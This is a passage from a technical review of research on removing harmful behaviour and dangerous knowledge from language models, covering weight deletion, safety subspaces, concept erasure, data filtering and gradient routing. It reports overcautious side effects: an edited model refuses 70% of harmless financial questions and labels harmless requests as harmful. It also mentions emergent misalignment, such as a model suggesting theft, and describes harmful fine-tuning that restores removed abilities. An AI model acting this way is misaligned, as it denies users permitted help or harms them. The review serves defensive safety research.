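The size of the change explains the differences better than the number of layers edited, since the hiring study edited every layer and lost little capability. Moving a résumé's race component to the midpoint keeps the activation among values the model often produces, while adding a strong "humorous" feature to an exam answer does not. Anthropic also suspected that adding features can create internal states that are "ungrammatical" to the model. Removal can push activations too far as well, as the failure of directional ablation on Gemma 3 shows.

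The studies also targeted different attributes. Race should be irrelevant to almost every MMLU question and to a fair hiring decision, whereas style and language affect every word of an answer. The hiring study may therefore have found little loss of capability partly because its tests did not require the information it targeted. Neither that study nor the one on biographies tested abilities that depend on gender, such as working out whom "she" refers to.

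The effects of layer and overlap are hard to separate in most of these comparisons. Llama's German and Hindi results differed in layer, but also in language and operation, since one raised harmless features and the other removed harmful ones. Upadhyaya and Sikdar ran one experiment that changed only the choice of features. At layer 19 of Qwen, they switched off harmless features for Vietnamese and replaced the harm features with Chinese ones. When they used the features that best predicted harm, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 points because Qwen changed to another language. When they used features chosen for low overlap with language, it fell by only about 1 point. But these features also reduced harmful responses less, by 2.4 points instead of 4.0.

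## Whether harmful behaviour depends on its own weights

Unlike steering, an edit to a model's weights stays in every copy of the model. But it preserves useful abilities only if harmful behaviour depends on weights, or directions in the weights, that those abilities do not need. Two studies seem to conflict on this. One found no directions specific to safety, and the other greatly reduced harmful answers by deleting at most one weight in 100,000.

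### Filtering updates through the directions of safety training

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests after its main training. Later fine-tuning can undo this, even if only a small part of the new data is harmful. Several proposed defences assume that safety training changes the weights along a few identifiable directions, which later updates should avoid. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

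1. Subtract the weights before safety training from the weights after it. This gives a matrix of changes, D, for each weight matrix in the network.
2. Use singular value decomposition to list the directions in D in order of how much of the change lies along them. If the columns of U are the first k directions, then P = UUᵀ projects onto them, and I − P deletes them.
3. Fine-tune the safe model on a new task, and call the resulting change T.
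4. Add only PT to the safe model, or only (I − P)T, and test the result.

Developers' safety training also teaches models to be helpful, so the researchers repeated the experiments with directions from models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers. For one random control, they drew k directions at random from the full list for D. For the other, they took k directions from a matrix of random numbers.

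In the first experiment, T came from fine-tuning on either 20,000 mathematical word problems or 4,000 harmful answers. In both cases, the share of the update that P kept, ‖PT‖² / ‖T‖², grew in proportion to k, and it grew just as fast for random directions. So neither update was concentrated in the main safety directions, but those directions still had more effect than random ones. The table shows the results of adding the part of T along a quarter of the directions. Maths accuracy is for models fine-tuned on word problems, and harmfulness, which another language model rated from 1 to 5, is for models fine-tuned on harmful answers.

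| Model | Measure | No update | Random quarter | Top quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Maths accuracy | 13% | 16% | 21% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Maths accuracy | 47% | 50% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | Maths accuracy | 20% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

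Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, good or bad. In Llama 2 7B, however, the top quarter of directions produced 36% of the full increase in harmfulness and a random quarter produced 10%, while for maths the figures were 40% and 30%. The top directions may therefore carry some information about safety in that model.

Even if harmful behaviour does depend on its own weights, removing directions from the fine-tuning update was not enough to filter out the harm. In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% word problems and 20% harmful answers. This raised the maths accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96. When they removed half of the directions from the update, accuracy fell to 75–76% and harmfulness to 1.46–1.60, however they chose the directions. This removed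 most of the improvement in maths but left a quarter to almost half of the added harmfulness. Removing the main safety directions reduced usefulness more than removing random ones did, for a similar reduction in harm.

A safety subspace might still exist outside the main directions of safety training. If so, the updates from safety training and harmful fine-tuning should share it, since one makes the model safer and the other makes it less safe. But these two updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. The harmful update had more in common with the one from maths fine-tuning. That comparison is weaker evidence than the projections, because the harmful and maths updates started from the same model and used the same brief training procedure, which may make them similar whatever the data.

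### Deleting individual weights

Orgad and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights instead of directions. They first collected harmful answers from each model with refusal bypassed. For every weight w, they then calculated

score = w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. The derivative measures how L responds to a small change in w, so setting w to zero changes L by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w. If w is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.02, the score is −0.01, and deleting the weight raises L by about 0.01, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore do most to support harmful answers.

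Many of these weights also support ordinary answers, so the researchers scored every weight on harmless instructions too, ignoring the sign, and kept the ones that mattered most for those. They set the rest of the harmful group to zero. Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights was enough, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

An automatic classifier rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, giving a low score to any answer without specific, usable information. With refusal bypassed, deleting the weights reduced harmfulness by 82% in Llama 3.1 8B, 95% in Qwen 2.5 14B and 91% in Qwen 2.5 32B, while scores on trivia questions dropped by at most five percentage points. The requests in this test came from the same collection as those used to choose the weights. The deletion was less effective on a separate collection, where Llama's score fell from 0.67 to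 0.35 and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46.

When asked for something harmful, the edited models often produced repetitive or meaningless text, although their answers to trivia questions stayed coherent. They had not simply become more likely to refuse, because the researchers had bypassed refusal. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect on harmfulness or usefulness.

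Deleting weights chosen for one type of harm also affected others. For example, deleting those that supported answers about malware substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had removed any request that belonged to both the training and the test category. Different types of harm therefore share some weights. In the two Qwen models, deleting only the weights within any consecutive half of the layers did not reproduce the full effect, so they are not all in one part of the network.

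### What the deletion damaged

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Average accuracy on language benchmarks | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |
| Harmless financial questions refused | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0% → 1.4% |
| Harmless financial questions answered with an apology | 0% → 0% | 0% → 73.0% |

The largest loss on standard benchmarks was in following instructions, which Orgad and colleagues attribute mainly to excessive caution. This caution was severe on the financial questions. Models learn to refuse some requests about money, such as how to profit from insider information, and the deletion extended these refusals to ordinary financial advice. A Llama model that refuses 70% of harmless questions on a subject has lost a useful ability, even if it still knows the subject, and a trivia benchmark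 would not detect the loss.

### Why safety training seems to increase separability

The same method worked much less well on most models without safety training. The version of Llama 3.1 8B from before instruction and safety training lost at most 57% of its harmfulness when trivia accuracy was allowed to drop by up to ten points, compared with 95% for the finished model. OLMo 3 7B allows a closer comparison because its developers published versions from each stage of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness within the same ten-point limit.

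| Last stage of training | Refusal partly bypassed | Refusal more fully bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 47% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, the deletion worked mostly by making the model refuse more often, so it had less effect when the model was prevented from refusing. After preference training, the deletion also made the model much less able to write harmful answers. So by the time the model had learned to prefer safe answers, some of the weights needed for harmful answers had become separable from those needed for useful ones.

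It is less clear that safety training caused this, because each later version had also received more training of other kinds. Mistral 7B Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, lost only 40% of its harmfulness under the stricter test, which suggests that the cause is safety training rather than instruction training in general. But the Qwen models were already highly separable before instruction training. They also refused some harmful requests at that stage, so the researchers suspect that their initial training data included examples of safe behaviour.

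### How both results can be true

A small set of weights need not correspond to a small set of directions. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the 1,000 weights on the diagonal are only 0.1% of the total, but setting them all to zero changes the output in all 1,000 directions. If those weights are equal in size, projecting onto any k directions keeps k/1,000 of that change, so no choice of directions does better than a random one. The method of Ponkshe and colleagues could therefore miss a small group of harmful weights scattered across rows and columns.

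The studies also selected their targets differently. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much safety training had changed the weights along them, without checking whether useful tasks depended on the same directions. Orgad and colleagues measured each weight's effect on harmful answers and excluded the weights that useful tasks depended on. Similarly, concept erasure methods that used labels for the useful task generally did less damage to it.

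The two studies also intervened at different stages. Orgad and colleagues deleted weights that a finished model was using to produce harmful text, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tried to keep a model safe by filtering what it learned in further training. Deletion also gave some protection against ordinary fine-tuning, though less for Qwen 2.5 32B than for Llama. After training on a general set of instructions, Llama's harmfulness was 0.30 without the deletion and 0.04 with it, while Qwen's was 0.22 without it and 0.15 with it.

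Harmful fine-tuning was a much harder test. Brief training on a small set of harmful examples largely restored the edited models' ability to give harmful answers, so the deletion had mostly suppressed that ability rather than removed it. The recovery was incomplete. When another language model rated from 1 to 10 how useful the answers would be to a malicious user, the median was 9 for unedited models, and the ratings for edited models were lower. Some of the edited models' answers had the format of harmful instructions but no usable content.

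This recovery fits the results of Ponkshe and colleagues. If harmful fine-tuning uses the same directions as any other learning, a model can rebuild a harmful ability without the deleted weights, as long as the underlying knowledge remains. Both studies are also compatible with successful steering. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but dispute that safety has its own subspace that survives further training.

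### Whether understanding harm uses the same weights as producing it

A model that moderates content needs to recognise harm without producing it. Orgad and colleagues tested whether these abilities can be separated by asking models to judge whether requests were harmful and explain why. The edited models often refused even these questions, so the researchers bypassed the refusals to see which abilities remained.

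| Ability, with refusal bypassed | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations, from 1 to 5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests recognised | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |

Most of the understanding survived, but Llama now labelled about a third of harmless requests as harmful. The separation also worked less well in reverse. When the researchers deleted the weights that supported Llama's explanations, its harmful answers disappeared too, because much of what it wrote about harmful subjects became incoherent. They found no way to delete Llama's ability to recognise harm without damaging its trivia accuracy and general coherence.

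A small study from December 2025 seems to contradict the idea that describing harm and producing it are separable. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on material about insecure code, mixed with ordinary code, then asked it to write programs.

| Fine-tuning material | Programs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
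| Insecure code with warnings not to use it | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, such as stories about hackers | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings hardly helped. Every program from the model trained on them reproduced the warning format along with everything else in the examples. Enkhbayar then used a sparse autoencoder to examine another model, Gemma 2 2B. One feature had an activity of 150–180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model uses the same representation for warning about a flaw and for implementing it.

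The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. Both kinds of output contained insecure code, so a feature for that code should be active in both, even if the model represents the warning separately. The descriptions without code are a better test of whether learning about a flaw teaches a model to produce it, and they had a much smaller effect. All the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 programs per condition. If so, the descriptions raised the number of insecure programs from 5 to 10, which could easily be due to chance.

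The two studies are more compatible than they first appear, because training on a warning followed by bad code gives a model practice at writing bad code, whatever the warning means. Orgad and colleagues asked for an explanation of the harm without the harmful content. Enkhbayar also found that setting four related features to zero while the model ran left 88% of programs insecure, whereas keeping them at zero during fine-tuning reduced the figure to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. Preventing a model from learning a behaviour may be easier than removing it afterwards.

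### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When asked about an unhappy marriage, one model fine-tuned on bad medical advice suggested stealing from the husband. Orgad and colleagues tested whether deleting weights before fine-tuning could stop the behaviour from spreading, using training data on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice.

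1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 examples from one domain, and collect its answers to 1,000 other prompts from that domain.
2. Use those answers to score the weights of the original model, and delete the ones that support the bad answers but matter little for ordinary tasks.
3. Fine-tune the edited model on the 5,000 examples, and ask it general questions.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the fine-tuning domain. Deleting the weights reduced such answers for every model and domain, and in most cases deleting weights chosen from one domain also worked for another. The edited models learned the narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, as well as unedited ones did, but they were less likely to generalise from it.

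Deleting the weights for harmful answers affected emergent misalignment only occasionally and much more weakly. The two problems are therefore partly separable, and an edit for one protects poorly against the other. The models mostly remained useful, although Qwen 2.5 14B lost a significant amount of coding ability after the deletion based on extreme sports.

This result slightly weakens the pessimistic reading of Ponkshe and colleagues, because an edit before fine-tuning changed how far harmful learning spread. But it does not show that an edit can stop a model from learning harmful behaviour from harmful data.

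### Why facts were harder to remove

Orgad and colleagues also applied their method to factual knowledge, choosing weights from the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions. As factual accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so the trade-off curve no longer had a sharp bend. The dependence seems to run one way, because writing a useful harmful answer requires facts, while answering trivia doesn't require the ability to write harmful instructions.

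Trivia is a very broad target, however, covering everything from sport to chemistry. Removing one subject may be easier, especially with a finer tool than deleting whole weights. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, developed such a tool, called PISCES, for subjects such as Harry Potter, golf and uranium. It edits the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a language model that seem to store much of its factual knowledge. An MLP's output is a weighted sum

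a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are rows of a weight matrix, and the input determines the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on. A sparse autoencoder that has learned to split these outputs into features can therefore split the stored vectors too.

1. For each feature, list the words that it makes most or least likely. Keep the features whose lists consist mainly of words about the subject, and check them by hand.
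2. Find the stored vectors in which these features are strongest.
3. Set the features to negative values in those vectors, rebuild the vectors, and put them back into the model.

Suppose a stored vector is 0.6 times a golf direction plus 0.8 times a chess direction. Deleting the whole vector would remove both, but PISCES can reverse the golf part and keep the chess part. Ponkshe and colleagues also worked with directions, but chose them by the size of a change in the weights, not by their meaning.

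Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven subjects, then tried to restore them by fine-tuning on text about each subject, with passages that answered the test questions removed. The table compares PISCES with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, and MEMIT, which rewrites individual facts in the weights. All scores are percentages of the original model's score.

| Model and method | Erased subject | Similar subjects | General knowledge (MMLU) | Erased subject after relearning |
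|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally until the relearning test, where the model edited with RMU regained nearly everything. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES, but the model lost more than 40% of its general knowledge, so damage to the network may explain the resistance. Even PISCES left enough information for the models to recover half to two thirds of their original accuracy. It worked best for subjects with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium. When a subject required editing more features, the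 model also tended to lose more general knowledge.

That test required written answers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, found that PISCES performs poorly when the model must instead choose from four answers. Other methods show the same gap. After RMU, Gemma answered 7.3% of written questions about the erased subject correctly, but 43.4% of multiple-choice ones, well above the 25% expected from guessing. An edit can therefore stop a model from producing a fact while leaving it able to recognise it, much as deleting the weights for harmful answers left most of the model's understanding of harm intact.

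Suslik and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining knowledge was in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Their method, EMBER, approximates each embedding e as a sum of shared directions:

e ≈ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …

For each direction z, the method keeps only the 1% of tokens with the largest coefficients y, so a direction might link "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". It then selects directions that are much stronger in tokens found only in text about the subject than in tokens found only in general text, and another language model checks the selection. Finally, it multiplies these directions by their coefficients and a strength setting, and subtracts the results from the embeddings of the subject's tokens.

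EMBER can be added to methods that edit the MLPs. The researchers combined it with RMU; CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress a subject's autoencoder features; and SNMF, which removes directions found by factorising MLP activations. The results below are averages over 18 subjects for Llama 3.1 8B, measured with multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Erased subject | Erased subject after relearning | Similar subjects |
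|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 84.4% | Not applicable | 92.4% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% |

Adding EMBER to RMU barely changed accuracy on the erased subject at first, but the model later regained much less of that accuracy, so the embeddings had evidently helped it relearn. The direction of the edit mattered as well as the choice of tokens. EMBER alone reduced accuracy on the subject to 45.8%, whereas adding random noise to the same embeddings left it at 76.9%.

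The side effects depended on how specific a token was to the subject. Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry after EMBER erased Harry Potter from it. But after EMBER erased Valentine's Day from Llama, Llama responded to a request for a romantic film with a repetitive loop. EMBER edited at most 174 of Llama's tokens for any subject, all of them English, so the same knowledge may still be accessible in other languages.

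SNMF with EMBER came closest to removing the knowledge, with accuracy after relearning at 35%, only ten points above guessing, but it also reduced accuracy on similar subjects by 16 points. These results show that factual knowledge is more separable than the trivia experiment suggested.

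## Training a model so that unwanted knowledge can be removed

PISCES and EMBER edit a model quite precisely after training, but the edited models could still relearn some of the erased knowledge. Developers can instead leave the unwanted text out of training or control which weights learn from it.

### Leaving the text out

Data filtering removes documents about the target before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using a filter with two stages:

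1. A language model extracts technical terms from papers on the dangerous subjects. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data, which lets through about 92% of documents.
2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem to be about the target.

Running both stages added less than 1% to the training compute. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and rejects all documents flagged by the word list, about 8% of the total.

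The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the other options. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions.

| Measure | No filter | Word list only | Word list, with the classifier added for the last tenth of training |
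|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering reduced accuracy on the harder version of the test to about chance and hardly changed scores on benchmarks of general ability. Those benchmarks are a weak test of whether the model kept knowledge related to what was filtered out, though, because only a few of MMLU's 57 subjects involve biology.

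Filtering showed its clearest advantage over unlearning in the relearning test. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens about the dangerous subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning much better than models protected by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models learned no dangerous biology from it.

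Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as readily as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Filtering also seems to work less well for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues found that another group's models, trained on data filtered for harmful content, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that filtering works better for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, than for a tendency such as rudeness, which needs no precise knowledge. That would fit the earlier 4chan experiment, in which adding toxic text made toxicity easier to suppress.

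### Why labelling errors matter

A filter can only remove the dangerous documents it detects, and it also removes some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. If 10,000 of a million documents were dangerous, a filter with those figures would catch 9,800 and miss 200, but it would also discard about 12,500 harmless documents. Many of these would be about related biology, since they most resemble the dangerous ones.

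Raising the classifier's threshold keeps more of the harmless documents but also more of the dangerous ones. With a much higher threshold, O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removed less than 1% of the documents in the main phase of training.

The documents a filter misses may matter more as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and datasets got larger. If the same holds for dangerous knowledge, a larger dataset needs a more accurate filter, because the same error rate lets more dangerous documents through.

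### Gradient routing

Gradient routing keeps the unwanted text but controls where the network learns from it. Training normally changes each weight w by a small step against the gradient of the loss L:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Gradient routing multiplies some of the gradients by a mask that depends on the text, so that a mask of 0 stops that text from changing the weights behind it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used this to remove knowledge in three steps:

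1. Add extra neurons to some of the network's layers.
2. Train the network from scratch. All the neurons help to predict every text, but on text about the target, the mask blocks or weakens learning in the original neurons of those layers. The extra neurons therefore do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The mask leaves predictions unchanged. If a is a layer's output and m is the mask, the network computes

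m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

The function "stop" passes on the value of a but blocks its gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so this affects only learning.

A simple experiment shows why this can help when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that predicting the word "California" could change only one coordinate of its activations in the chosen layers. The words most aligned with that coordinate then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California". They call this absorption. Once some neurons have learned a useful feature from labelled text, they also help predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the error on that text, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same feature.

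Researchers compared gradient routing with filtering on a small model trained on children's stories, where the target was any story that mentioned trees or forests. When some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more of the target than filtering did, because of absorption. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the hardest method to undo. Routing also made the model worse on other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

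The method was less selective on a model with 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on papers about dangerous biology by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by 1.94. The removal became selective only after brief repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology papers, which left increases of 0.18 on the biology papers and 0.03 on web text. Loss on the other words in the biology papers was still 0.17 higher, so the removal extended beyond the 20 routed words.

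### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. It computes all the gradients as usual, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. Earlier versions blocked gradients as they passed back through the activations, which also distorted learning in other weights.

A model with 254 million weights was trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to be removed. In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons were reserved for biology.

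| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | All | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of other articles | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining 90% of other articles, treated as unlabelled | All | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The second row prepares the model for this by giving it practice without those weights.

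The third row matters because an article about medicine may contain a lot of biology. Shilov and colleagues measured how much the rest of the network learns from such text by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Filtering would have left all 144 million tokens to train the whole network.

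They also measured which weights the unlabelled text changed. Without masking, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than it changed the other weights. This supports the absorption explanation.

For the Wikipedia model, they compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, the share of training compute an ordinary model could skip and still perform as well. At a penalty of 67%, for example, an ordinary model would need only 33% of the compute.

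| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge, meaning that it improved, because the filtered models were trained on more general text in the time freed by filtering. Masking, by contrast, made general training about 5% less efficient.

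The strict filter was a poor choice because it destroyed most of the benefit of training on the neighbouring subjects and removed hardly more biology than the weak filter. Masking removed more biology than either filter. Removing 99% instead of 95% leaves the model with 1% of an ordinary model's training on biology instead of 5%, a fivefold difference. But masking also did much more damage to neighbouring subjects than the weak filter, so the better choice between them depends on how dangerous the last few per cent are.

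Masking resisted relearning as well as strict filtering did. Both models needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the ordinary model's performance, compared with 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU. To check whether general damage explained this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models had the same general performance. In this test, the masked model initially recovered faster than the weakly filtered one, so some of the removal was superficial, although the two later converged.

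Even before deletion, the masked model's compute penalty on biology was 85%, because confining biology to a few weights had limited how well the model could learn it. With looser masking and more reserved neurons, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. The penalty before deletion matters if a developer wants to give the full model to trusted users, such as medical researchers, and the reduced one to everybody else.

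### A separate module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a method for that purpose. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) adds several small MLPs beside the main one in each layer, one for each dual-use subject. The output of the combined layer is

h′ = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

E₁ is the main MLP, which is always on. The others are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training depends on the text:

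1. On virology text, for example, the main MLP and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, and the rest of the network learns from it only part of the time (half of the time in the main experiment).
2. On general text, the main network always learns. Part of the time, a randomly chosen module is also switched on, so that the model works well with or without it.

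After training, the developer switches off the modules that a user should not have. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio, which is closely related to the compute penalty. They first fit a curve to the loss of an ordinary model during training:

L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α)

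Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the curve. For any other model, the ratio is the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss, divided by the step that matches the ordinary model's final loss. A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and 0.5 means the ordinary model was equally good halfway through training. Small differences in loss can produce large differences in the ratio. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is 0, a loss 7% above the ordinary model's final value gives a ratio of about 0.5.

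The ratio for a removed subject is not usually near 0, because general text also teaches the grammar and common words that help predict text on that subject. An experiment with a small model and children's stories shows this. The researchers gave four story topics their own modules and compared GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering trained a separate model for each combination of topics. LoRA trained one model on general text, froze it, and added a small set of weights for each topic. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trained a finished model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on text about the removed topics.

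| Method | General text | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics missing from their training data, so 0.78 is the baseline for GRAM. One prompt described a boy who woke to a strange whirring noise outside. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module for alien stories was on, and with tiny robots in the fields when it was off.

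### Results on dual-use subjects

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM performed nearly as well as the ordinary model on general text, and virology reached a ratio of about 0.98 with its module on. On removed subjects, GRAM scored about the same as filtering, but used a fifth of the compute needed to train the five filtered models.

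To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted relearning about equally well, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. This attack was much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues used, which fine-tuned on 305 million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models.

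GRAM differed from LoRA in two other tests. Switching on all four GRAM modules left virology performance unchanged, whereas switching on all the LoRA additions worsened performance on every subject. In the second test, on models with 400 million weights, half of the training data had no labels. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, and GRAM trained on it with all the modules on. The ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both others, while on general text GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. However, the missing labels were chosen at random, and a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which a module may not absorb as easily.

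Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. General performance and virology stayed close to the ordinary model at every size, but as the models grew, the ratio on removed subjects fell and relearning restored less of the lost performance. The results for GRAM and LoRA were close to those for filtering throughout.

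The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, so leaving out a subject affects them little, while larger models learn more subject-specific material that general text cannot replace. If so, the falling ratio partly reflects improvement in the ordinary model. Roland and colleagues point out in their accompanying blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model with a low ratio could therefore be better at cybersecurity than a small model with a high one.

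The relearning trend is also less encouraging than it looks. The attack used the same amount of text at every model size, so larger models received less of it relative to their original training. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's virology score was unusually high, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined gradients during training.

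### A controlled test of entanglement

These methods all try to keep subjects apart, but comparing them does not show whether entanglement itself makes unlearning harder. Wybitul and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier. They used selective gradient masking, with biology as the target, to vary the entanglement of six models with 254 million weights each. One model was trained in the ordinary way, and the others had masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The researchers did not delete the reserved weights afterwards, because they wanted masking only to change how the models represented biology.

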